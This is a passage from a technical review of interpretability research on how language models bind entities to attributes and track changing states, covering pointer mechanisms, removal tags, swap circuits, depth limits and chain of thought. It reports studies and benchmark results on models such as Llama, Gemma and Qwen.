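| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
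| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. In the second passage, Ann is in group 2 and loves pie. A positional pointer would therefore contain "group 2" and lead to **jam**, which is in group 2 in the original passage. A lexical pointer would contain "Ann" and lead to **ale**, which Ann loves in the original. A reflexive pointer would lead to **pie**, wherever it appears in the original. If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

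The patch might have produced "pie" by carrying over a finished answer instead of a pointer, since pie was the right answer to the second prompt. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second passage so that Ann loved cod, which appears nowhere in the original. Patching at the same layer no longer produced the second prompt's answer, as expected if the activation held a pointer to something missing from the original passage. Patching one layer later made the model answer "cod". The model could therefore give an answer absent from its passage, and the earlier activation did not yet contain one.

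### The weak middle

With 20 groups, the answer after patching almost always followed the positional pointer when that pointer led to the start or end of the list. When it led to the middle, only about 20% of answers followed it, and many of the rest followed the lexical or reflexive pointer. The reflexive pointer mattered more when the requested entity came first in its clause, the lexical pointer mattered more when the entity came last, and both contributed when the entity was in between.

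Some answers matched none of the three predictions, and these became rarer with distance from the group that the positional pointer indicated. The model seemed to represent that group's position too roughly to distinguish it from its neighbours. Similarly, linear probes could easily separate the first and last groups from the others, but activations for the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap increased as the list grew.

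The pattern held in all nine models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and the other about musicians, genres and instruments. Only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B were tested on all ten tasks, which included laboratory experiments, sports events and entries in a Python dictionary. In the Qwen family, position had more influence in larger models. Varying the wording from clause to clause, as in "was left in" or "ended up in", made little difference.

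The models gave these neighbouring answers after a patch had made the pointers conflict, not when they ran unpatched. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the entity that both pointed to. According to their slides, accuracy on unpatched prompts stayed above 98% as the number of groups grew, even though the models relied less on position, so a shift from position to names is not in itself a sign of failure.

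It makes the model more dependent on the remaining pointers. In another test, the researchers patched in lexical or reflexive pointers to entities that the original passage did not mention. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the group that position indicated. If ordinary text ever weakens the lexical and reflexive pointers, the model would most likely answer from a nearby group.

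### Adding the pointers together

To describe how the pointers combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that predicts the logit *Y<sub>i</sub>* for the answer in group *i*. Let *p*, *l* and *r* be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead. Then

*Y<sub>i</sub>* = *w*<sub>pos</sub> · N(*i*; *p*, σ(*p*)²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub>(*l*) · [*i* = *l*] + *w*<sub>ref</sub>(*r*) · [*i* = *r*]

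N is a bell curve centred on group *p*, so the positional pointer also raises the logits of neighbouring groups. Its width, σ, depends on *p*, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two pointers each raise the logit of only one group. The *w* terms are weights fitted to the data.

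Accuracy can stay high even when position is blurred. In an invented example with only three groups, the positional pointer adds 2 to the logit of the right group, which is in the middle, and 1.6 to the logit of each neighbour. Each group's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, so the right group gets only 43%. If a lexical pointer adds another 3 to the right group's logit, that group's probability rises to 94%.

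The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B on the music task. For each of the 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r* possible with 20 groups, they made 150 patches and averaged the model's probabilities. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations, then tested the formula on combinations not used for fitting. They measured the fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they have no overlap. The table gives the scores by the requested entity's position in its clause.

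| Version of the formula | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position raises only one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, raising one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

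Removing the lexical pointer has little effect when the requested entity comes first, and the same is true of the reflexive pointer when the entity comes last. Both results are as expected, given that attention runs only backward.

The full formula's average score, 0.95, is the "95% agreement" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report in their abstract. It measures how closely the formula matches the model's probabilities, not the share of answers that are right. On the same task in Qwen2.5-7B, the formula scored 0.92 to 0.94. Position alone averaged only 0.44, but it would do better on unpatched prompts. The pointers disagree in most of the 8,000 combinations but rarely in ordinary text, and a formula that puts all its probability on one group scores poorly whenever the model picks another.

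The pointers also affect one another in ways the formula leaves out. The researchers fixed the positional pointer on group 6 and the reflexive pointer on group 14, then moved the lexical pointer along the list. Near group 6, the lexical pointer had a stronger effect than usual and the positional pointer had a weaker one. Near group 14, the reflexive pointer suppressed the lexical pointer. When the lexical and positional pointers were far apart, neither changed the other's effect. Simple addition still predicts the probabilities well, so these interactions are probably secondary.

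### Inside the attention heads

Patching a whole activation shows that it contains several pointers, but not how an attention head uses them. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) examined the match between queries and keys directly in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Their prompts had nine objects in nine boxes.

To isolate order, the researchers measured how queries varied together with the keys of boxes in the matching position, then compared this with the same measurement for boxes in other positions. The difference identified the directions in which a query and a key match by order. They isolated the object's identity in a similar way, by changing which object the prompt asked about. Order usually took up only 2 or 3 dimensions of the space, and identity took up 9 or 10.

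A query can then be written as a sum, *q* = *q*<sub>order</sub> + *q*<sub>identity</sub> + *q*<sub>rest</sub>. Multiplying by a key gives

*q* · *k* = *q*<sub>order</sub> · *k* + *q*<sub>identity</sub> · *k* + *q*<sub>rest</sub> · *k*

so each part makes its own contribution to the score that determines where the head reads. To test these parts, Lee and colleagues took the keys of the right box and a wrong one and swapped their order components. This moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, as did swapping their identity components. Swapping both moved most of it, while swaps in random directions had a negligible effect.

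This is close to direct evidence that a head matches pointers with addresses, and that positional and lexical matches add up within a single head. It also offers a way to detect a failing lookup before the model gives a wrong answer. In one example, a head gave some of its order score to Box B and some of its identity score to Box A. Both boxes were incorrect, and the head's final attention pattern could easily have hidden both mistakes. The method did not look for reflexive pointers, and part of each score remained unexplained.

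### When other text separates the groups

Most documents are far less tidy than a list of 20 clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on a messier version of the boxes task. They inserted filler sentences that mention nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", with up to 500 tokens between one group and the next.

Adding filler until the prompt was ten times longer hardly changed the mixture of pointers. With still more filler, the lexical pointer lost influence, while the positional pointer and the unmatched answers near it gained slightly. The positional pointer also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it was nearly useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but still worked fairly well for the second half.

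So the lexical pointer weakens just as the positional pointer becomes too imprecise to replace it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

They also tested whether the decline in the positional pointer came from longer prompts or from more groups. They padded shorter lists with filler until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. If length caused the decline, all the padded prompts should have given the same result, but the results still depended mainly on the number of groups. At these lengths, a short report about many agents should therefore weaken the positional pointer more than a longer report about a few.

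### Models that handle position differently

All nine of these models apply rotary position embedding (RoPE) at every layer, rotating the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position. Many newer models treat position differently from layer to layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiment on 22 open models to find out whether this changes how they look up answers.

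They divided the number of answers that followed the positional pointer by the number that followed either of the other two. Every model with uniform RoPE had a ratio of at least 0.59, with Qwen2.5-72B highest at 1.85. Every model with a mixed design, including Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Command R7B and SmolLM3, had a ratio of 0.53 or less. The two groups overlapped on some tasks, and in several models more than a third of the answers fitted none of the three predictions. But the earlier finding that position is the main pointer seems to apply to one generation of designs, not to language models in general.

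These models differ in more than how they encode position, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined three small models that another team had trained under the same conditions, each with 665 million parameters. The first used RoPE in every layer. The second did too, but half its layers could read only the nearest 128 tokens. The third had the same restriction and also removed RoPE from the layers that could read the whole text. Only the third relied less on position than the first, with a ratio of 0.14 against 0.30. A linear probe could read a box's place in the list from the third model's activations 83% of the time, against 95% for the first. A probe for the object in the box was about 99% accurate for both, so the design had weakened the model's record of order without affecting its record of the pairing.

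Removing RoPE from those layers helped on some tasks and hurt on others. When the task was to return every number filed under one label in a text of about 16,000 tokens, the model without RoPE in those layers scored 81%. An otherwise identical model that kept RoPE there scored 44%, and the plain RoPE model scored 35%. When the task was to choose one of four labels and ignore the rest, the model without RoPE in those layers scored 88%, the otherwise identical model 93%, and the plain RoPE model 97%. Each label had four words, and giving all the labels two words in common widened the gap between the first model, which scored 57%, and the plain RoPE model, which scored 85%. In texts twice as long, between 82% and 94% of the first model's wrong answers were binding errors, meaning numbers that belonged to one of the other labels. Most of the plain RoPE model's mistakes were also binding errors,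 but it made fewer of them.

Models that look things up mainly by name may therefore have particular trouble when the names are similar. Such mistakes could easily occur in a log where "review-agent-east" and "review-agent-west" take turns, but nobody has yet tested this comparison on larger models or real logs.

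## What happens when the facts change?

Most pairings in the lookups described so far stay true to the end of the passage, but pairings in a log often change. Servers go down and come back, files move, and one agent hands a task to another, so a model has to work out which pairings still hold. Much of the research on how models do this uses a task from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). The box passages that Dai, Prakash and their colleagues used resemble the opening lines of this task.

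### The box task

Each scenario lists the contents of seven boxes and then changes them with up to 12 operations. *Put* adds a new object to a box, *remove* takes an object out, and *move* transfers an object from one box to another. A short version with three boxes might read:

*The map is in Box 1, the cup is in Box 2 and the key is in Box 3. Put the coin into Box 2. Remove the key from Box 3. Move the map from Box 1 to Box 2. Box 2 contains the …*

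The answer is the cup, the coin and the map.

| After this sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | map | cup | key |
| Put the coin into Box 2 | map | cup, coin | key |
| Remove the key from Box 3 | map | cup, coin | empty |
| Move the map from Box 1 to Box 2 | empty | cup, coin, map | empty |

Kim and Schuster ask about all 7 boxes at the start and after each of 12 operations, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. An answer counts as right only if it lists every object in the box and nothing else. They choose the objects at random from a list of 100 nouns, so knowing where such things usually belong doesn't help.

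Kim and Schuster were strict because of an earlier test, in which researchers had used probes to read the contents of seven beakers from models' activations. The probes were right about 75% of the time, but Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beakers in question still had their original contents. Many of the others were empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction to drain the beaker. Only 12.4% of the cases required combining the opening description with later changes, and the probes were right in 3.1% of those.

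In 2023, most models failed the box task by making outdated-value errors. Flan-T5 and the original GPT-3 mostly repeated what a box had held at the start. One GPT-3.5 model did better. After seven changes to the same box, it still gave the full contents correctly in more than 25% of cases. Kim and Schuster suspected that the GPT-3.5 models did better because they had trained on large amounts of code, since writing a correct program requires keeping track of its variables.

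Newer open models are considerably better, though far from perfect. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B two worked examples before each scenario. The model was right 91% of the time after one change to the box it was asked about, and 57% of the time after seven.

### Updating a picture or gathering the pieces

A model could solve the task by filling in the table above as the sentences arrive. It would always hold the current contents of every box and could answer any question by reading the last row.

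The other way is to wait until the question comes, then gather the relevant facts from the earlier sentences. For Box 2, that means finding the cup in the description, the coin in the *put* sentence and the map in the *move* sentence. The model never has to represent what Box 3 contains. However, it can't start until the question names the box, so it has to do all this in the few tokens that follow.

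Gathering is easy here because each sentence names both the object and the box. It is harder if the last operation reads "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", since the model must then work out what Box 1 held at that point. When Kim and Schuster tested this variant, the GPT-3.5 model's accuracy fell rapidly towards chance as changes accumulated. A small model, T5, was almost perfect on the ordinary task after fine-tuning, but nearly all its mistakes on this variant were on examples that required interpreting such sentences. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a version in which every move has this form and a scenario can have up to 31 operations, so an answer can depend on a long chain of earlier operations.

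### Probing for a running picture

Tang and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B keep a running record of the boxes' contents. They trained two sets of linear probes on the activation at the last token before the answer. The first set tested for a record of all the boxes by predicting which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of the 100 objects. The second set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question.

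In CodeLlama, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects that the passage mentioned (chance was about 0.12), while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). A third set of probes easily identified which objects the passage had mentioned. So by the end the model had information about many objects, but the probes could reliably recover the contents of only the queried box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast.

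The 0.9 figure somewhat overstates how well the probes work. Most of the objects in a passage are not in the queried box, so a probe can score well by usually answering "no". By a stricter count, the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were there.

A model might instead store each box's contents at the last sentence that changed them. Tang and colleagues tested this by probing the box number in each operation sentence for that box's contents at that point. In CodeLlama, the probes found only 29% of the objects, and just 13% of their positive predictions were correct. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%.

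Tang and colleagues concluded that the models gather the relevant objects in parallel once the question names a box, rather than working through the changes in order, one layer after another. If the models worked in order, the contents of the box before the last change should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. But probes for earlier states did best at around the same layers as probes for the final state. They also did worse overall, as expected if they were only picking up the overlap between the earlier and final contents. These tests used only scenarios that the model had answered correctly.

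The case is good but has a weakness. To keep prompts short, the researchers ran the probes without worked examples, and the models did poorly in that format. CodeLlama never got more than about 23% of the answers right, whatever the number of changes, and Llama-3.1-70B scored between 26% and 56%. A model that tracks boxes badly is not the best one to test for a continuously updated record of their contents. Llama-3.1-70B might work differently with the two examples that raised its accuracy to 91%, but the researchers did not probe it with those examples. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in some other form.

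### How a model removes an object

If a model gathers pieces instead of updating, *put* should be straightforward, because it adds one more pairing that the model can look up like any other. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles *put* sentences in much the same way as the opening description. In both cases, it uses the same directions in the activations to pass the object's place in the order to the last token. The heads that first bind an object to its box mostly differ between the two kinds of sentence, but the researchers could largely substitute one set for the other.

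The *Remove* operation is harder to handle because the earlier sentence that put the key in Box 3 is still in the text. Attention heads can still attend to that sentence, so something has to stop the model from answering "key".

Tang and colleagues first compared prompts with and without a *remove* sentence. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the passage, possibly because further mention of boxes and objects makes an object a more likely next word. The removed object's logit rose much less, so that object dropped in the ranking of candidates. Oddly, when the sentence removed an object from a box that the question wasn't about, that object also fell behind the others, though by less.

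To find the source, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each object-box pair as never having existed, existing or removed. In a *remove* sentence, the probes could detect "removed" at both the object's name and the box's number. They then erased this information by subtracting the part of the activation that the probe uses. Erasing it at the object's name in early layers made the removed object reappear in the answer, but erasing it at the box's number did not.

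This suggests that the model puts a tag on the object that means roughly "gone", not "gone from Box 3". The tag then suppresses that object whichever box the question names. The activation at the box number contains the more precise fact, but the model doesn't seem to use it. That signal also weakens as operations accumulate, while the signal at the object stays fairly steady.

For *put*, the box number does matter. Erasing the "exists" tag there made the model omit the newly added object but keep the others. A *move* combines a removal with a *put*, leaving a removal tag on the object and an "exists" tag at its new box. Presumably the "exists" tag has to outweigh the removal tag when someone asks about the new box.

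Each tag stays in its own sentence until the model needs it, so the model does not build a running record of the tags as it reads. When Tang and colleagues trained probes to find all the tags so far at each new sentence, accuracy was close to chance.

Objects removed from other boxes also dropped in rank in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models the researchers tested. Code training is unlikely to be the cause, because the drop appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which the researchers describe as not trained on code.

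### Three failures that the tag predicts

Kim and Schuster's task could not have exposed this shortcut. Each object occurs only once, and every removal names the box that holds it, so removing the object from everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from that box. Tang and colleagues wrote three new tests, with 300 scenarios each, in which the two answers differ.

In the first test, the passage removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. If the cup is in Box 2 and the passage says to remove the cup from Box 1, the cup should still be in Box 2. In the second, two boxes hold the same kind of object, such as a pill, and the passage removes it from only one. In the third, the passage removes an object and later puts it into another box. A model that relies on the tag should leave the object out of its answer in all three tests.

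The table shows how often it did, and the share of those failures in which the object came back when the researchers erased the tag at the most effective layer.

| Test | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object put back later | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

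The second test is the most convincing. In the first, a reader might take "remove the cup from Box 1" as a slip and remove the cup from Box 2, so some of those failures may be reasonable guesses about what the writer meant. That explanation doesn't apply when both boxes contain a pill. The larger model still left out the remaining pill in more than a quarter of cases, and erasing the tag usually corrected the error.

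When an object is put back, the order of the sentences matters because the later one has to override the earlier one. Tang and colleagues think this is why erasing the tag repaired so few of CodeLlama's failures, since the model still has to order the operations correctly. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed this test, so its 50% repair rate is based on about three scenarios. Its success also suggests that the model can use a later *put* to cancel an earlier removal, and that a tag which suppresses an object everywhere can't be its whole mechanism.

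No one has found the rest of that mechanism either. Tang and colleagues patched the entire *remove* sentence to test whether it passes on the object's place in the order, as a *put* sentence does. This redirected the answer only about 15% of the time. They also saw signs of a box-specific removal signal that was too weak to overcome the general one.

These errors are omissions, which could matter in logs, where the same name often recurs. If an agent deletes `config.yaml` from a test server but leaves a file of the same name on the live server, a model with this shortcut could omit the file when describing the live server. Tang and colleagues used only boxes, so we don't know how often this would happen with real logs.

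### Swaps at lookup time

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied swaps, which move objects without removing any. In their basic task, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The passage then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model must say what is in Box R. They tested two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions.

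As before, a model could update its picture as soon as it reads the swap, so that R goes with the sock and S with the rabbit. Or it could leave the original pairs alone and apply the swap only when it looks up the answer. Oh and Demberg express the second option as a rule for changing binding IDs. If the passage swaps the boxes with IDs *i* and *j*, a question about the box with ID *k* looks up ρ(*k*) instead, where

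- ρ(*i*) = *j*,
- ρ(*j*) = *i*, and
- ρ(*k*) = *k* for every other box.

Here R and the rabbit share ID 0, S and the sock share ID 1, and T and the toy share ID 2. The swap gives ρ(0) = 1 and ρ(1) = 0. When asked about R, the model replaces 0 with 1 and retrieves the sock, which still has its original ID of 1. When asked about T, the model still looks up ID 2.

Two patching results favor this account. Information about the object's identity went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through the boxes, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rebuilt the pairs after the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through Box R.

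The second reason comes from an experiment in which Oh and Demberg copied activations from a run with a different arrangement, either at the full stop after the swap or at the last token before the answer. If the model had formed a complete representation of the new arrangement by the full stop, patching there should have carried over the answers for all three boxes. It had only a limited effect, confined to the box that the swap concerned in the question. Patching at the last token had a stronger and more consistent effect for every box. The model seems to record the swap when it reads it and compute the consequences later.

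They then found that some attention heads pass along information about the swap, while others shift the lookup to the partner's binding ID. Heads acting at the end of the prompt use that ID as a pointer and copy the object, much as in the lookback mechanism. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 0.34, about the same as guessing among three objects.

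| Model | Heads in the circuit | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Oh and Demberg also tested whether the pointer heads determine where the model reads from without carrying the object themselves. They copied only these heads' attention patterns from a second prompt into the first. When the second prompt required looking up the other ID, the logit of the object with that ID in the first prompt rose by 6.79. When the second prompt required the same ID but had different objects, the logit of the second prompt's answer rose by only 0.26.

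They also changed the ID encoded in the heads' query vectors, key vectors or both. In Gemma2-9B, changing either one moved attention towards the other pair, and changing both together cancelled the effect, as we would expect if the head matches one ID with another. The same pattern was faint in Gemma3-12B. In the two Llama models, changing the keys produced most of the effect, and changing both did not cancel it. The evidence therefore supports the general strategy in all four models, but clearly shows exact matching of IDs only in Gemma2-9B.

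### Chains of swaps

A single swap is not a hard test of this strategy. Oh and Demberg repeated the information-flow analysis with more boxes and a second swap that served as a distractor, and got consistent results. But a model can ignore a distractor. When swaps build on one another, delaying the work until the question doesn't reduce it.

Suppose the passage swaps R and S, then swaps S and T. The rabbit moves from R to S and then to T. The model can find what T contains by applying the rule for each swap, starting with the most recent. The second swap turns T's ID, 2, into 1, and the first turns 1 into 0, which leads to the rabbit. In the opposite order, the first swap leaves 2 unchanged and the second turns it into 1, so the model would output "sock". Each replacement depends on the result of the one before it, so a passage with 20 such swaps could require 20 steps in sequence.

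Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied what models do when trained to follow such chains, using a minimal version of the problem. Each token stands for a permutation, or rearrangement, of three or five objects, and after each token the model has to give the resulting order. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 permutations, some starting from pretrained weights and some from scratch.

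These models combined updates across layers, but in groups rather than one at a time. A sequence of permutations gives the same result however they are grouped, as long as their order stays the same, so a model can combine neighbours first and then combine the results. After one layer, the activation at the eighth token can represent the combined effect of permutations 7 and 8. After two layers it can cover 5 to 8, and after three layers 1 to 8. Each layer doubles the span, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations, because 2<sup>7</sup> = 128.

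Li and colleagues found the expected signs of this doubling. The share of final orders that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. They also changed the first permutation in a sequence and tried to undo the effect by restoring the original activations for the first few tokens. In deeper layers, they had to restore more tokens to have any effect, because the information had already moved to later tokens.

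Some models used a variant that first determines whether the overall rearrangement is equivalent to an even or an odd number of swaps. A model can do this by counting the odd rearrangements in the sequence, without tracking any object's position. With five objects, this narrows the possible orders from 120 to 60. The model then finds the right one by combining neighbours as before. Whether a model learned the plain method or the variant depended on its architecture, its starting weights and even the order of the training data. Models with the plain method generally worked better on longer sequences, but both kinds failed abruptly beyond a certain length, typically close to that of the training sequences.

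Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of these models. The intermediate layers hold a summary of what a sequence of changes does to the world, rather than a picture of the world at each moment. This differs both from keeping the running table of boxes and from processing no changes until someone asks.

### What fixed depth rules out

A transformer can't simply carry out one update after another, because it processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel and passes information from layer to layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another, and a longer passage doesn't add layers.

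Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, set out the consequences using two classes of problems from circuit theory. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided their size doesn't grow too fast. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. NC<sup>1</sup> allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among its hardest problems. Unless the two classes are the same, which most experts doubt, no transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can track these rearrangements for sequences of every length.

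Their everyday example has five people who each hold a coin and trade coins in pairs. "Alice and Carl trade coins" doesn't say which coins, so the effect of each trade depends on all the earlier ones. Merrill and colleagues note that Kim and Schuster's original format is not in this hardest group. A sentence like "Move the book into Box 2" gives both the object and its destination, so the last sentence that mentions the book is enough to locate it. Three boxes are also easier than five, because a circuit of fixed depth can track any number of rearrangements of three objects. Oh and Demberg's basic task has only one swap, but it would be outside the hardest group even with more.

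The limit applies to inputs of unbounded length, and real models can be far from reaching it. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a model's depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length to track any system with a fixed number of states. Five coins in five hands are such a system, with 120 states. With their construction, 32 layers are enough for 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, which is enough in principle to track seven changes to a box, so its mistakes after seven changes must come from what it learned.

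Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of rearrangements and recorded how many layers they needed to exceed 90% accuracy. For the hard problem, the number rose with the length of the sequence, as the theory predicts. It also rose for an easier problem that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each token, learned both with a single layer. Mamba and S4, which also read text token by token, needed more layers for longer sequences, as transformers did, and the researchers proved that both are subject to the same limit.

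### Why writing the steps down helps

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. After each trade, it writes down who now holds which coin. For the next trade it needs only that line and one new sentence, so each update takes a small, fixed amount of depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) note in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that each token the model writes can serve as "a kind of recurrent state". This is the theoretical argument for having models write down the state to avoid tracking errors.

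Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track any system with a fixed number of states if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, the model gains little, and they knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. One line of reasoning about a long list of trades is therefore unlikely to help a model much. The proofs assume a slightly idealised transformer, but *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that written steps also improved shallow transformers in experiments. These findings have held up in later work. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results without chain of thought place transformers inside TC<sup>0</sup>, while enough written steps take them beyond it.

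Tang and colleagues offer another hypothesis, which they did not test, for why written steps help with the box task. The signals at the box numbers weaken as operations accumulate, and writing down intermediate results would shorten the distance over which those signals have to last. That may well be true of *put*, where the signal at the box number affects the answer. It fits *remove* less well, because there the model uses the tag at the object, which hardly weakens.

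### Why the studies disagree

Two studies of general-purpose models found that the models keep the text's original pairings and work out the changes when they reach the question. The study of permutations found models that combine the changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the wording. Their operations name each object, so a model can retrieve the name from the text without representing the box's updated contents, which isn't possible with permutation tokens because they name no objects.

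Oh and Demberg's results show that this explanation is incomplete. Their swap sentence names two boxes and no objects, and the models still did not update the pairs in advance. But the models hardly needed to for a single swap, so naming could still matter when swaps form a chain.

Training is at least as likely a cause. Li and colleagues trained their models on a million sequences of permutations and nothing else, rewarding them for giving the right order after each permutation. A model trained on ordinary text gets no such reward for working out the contents of a box that the text never mentions again. On this view, models gather information at the end because that suits ordinary text, and they would learn to combine updates if their training required it.

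The studies can't separate the effects of wording, training, length and number of objects, because they differ in all four. To separate them, someone could fine-tune one model on long chains of swaps, with the objects named in half of the chains, and then check both halves for the doubling pattern. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language. The experiments on boxes and swaps also examined models of at most 70 billion parameters answering without written reasoning. A frontier agent that reasons at length before it answers could be tracking the current state in the text it writes, which these probes would not have examined.

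## How well do models track entities over long texts?

In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that models trained mainly on text failed the box task, which requires following objects through numbered boxes, even at 175 billion parameters. A 2024 follow-up found robust tracking only in open models that had at least 7 billion parameters and heavy training on code. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that the task itself partly explained these results. They argue that it is more like running a program than reading, and that people would find it difficult without pen and paper.

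### Objects in short stories

Drożdż and Heilbron instead used short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Lila puts a postcard in a drawer, notices a letter there, then moves the postcard to a box and the letter to a bag. The reader must then say where the letter is. The simplest stories have one object and one place, and the hardest have four of each.

The test had two versions. In the open version, people and models had to name the location. In the choice version, people picked one of two answers. For models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character later takes the object from the right place and one in which she takes it from a wrong place. Guessing would score 50% on the choice version.

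The 48 human participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a version, the rest averaged 75.3% on the open version and 79.3% on the choice version. Accuracy on the open version fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for stories with three objects and interleaved moves, the hardest that people attempted. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the number of things to follow seems to have mattered more than the length of the text.

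Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B were nearly perfect at every level. In the older Pythia family, accuracy on the choice version rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and the 410-million-parameter model already matched people. Replacing the objects with made-up words, or with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness, changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points, so the models were not just guessing based on where objects usually go.

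The result for small models holds only for the choice version. On the open version, where a model has to name the location, models without instruction training did no better than chance. Among instruction-trained OLMo 2 models, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 55.3% on this version and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 93.5%. In several of the published examples of the choice version, the wrong continuation names a place that the story never mentioned, so a model could reject it without tracking any entities.

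The finding about the 70-billion-parameter models is stronger, because they did as well on the open version. The comparison with people is still uneven, because the participants were under time pressure and a transformer can attend to the whole story while it answers. The stories are also only a few sentences long.

### Chains of swaps

In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) tested models from 2024 or earlier on longer chains of changes. In one of their three tasks, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they make up to ten swaps. The other two tasks involve people changing places in a line and switches turning lights on or off in three rooms. The table gives accuracy on the first task, based on about 50 sequences. The last row shows the score for ignoring every swap and answering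 from the opening description.

| Number of swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 25% | 31% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason in writing | 100% | 100% | 72% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignoring all swaps | 100% | 35% | 40% | 37% | 40% | 34% |

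Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B performed close to chance after three swaps. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes, but it was probably writing out the steps without being told to. The length of its answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of updates, compared with 0.35 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o's score is therefore weak evidence of what a model can track without writing anything down.

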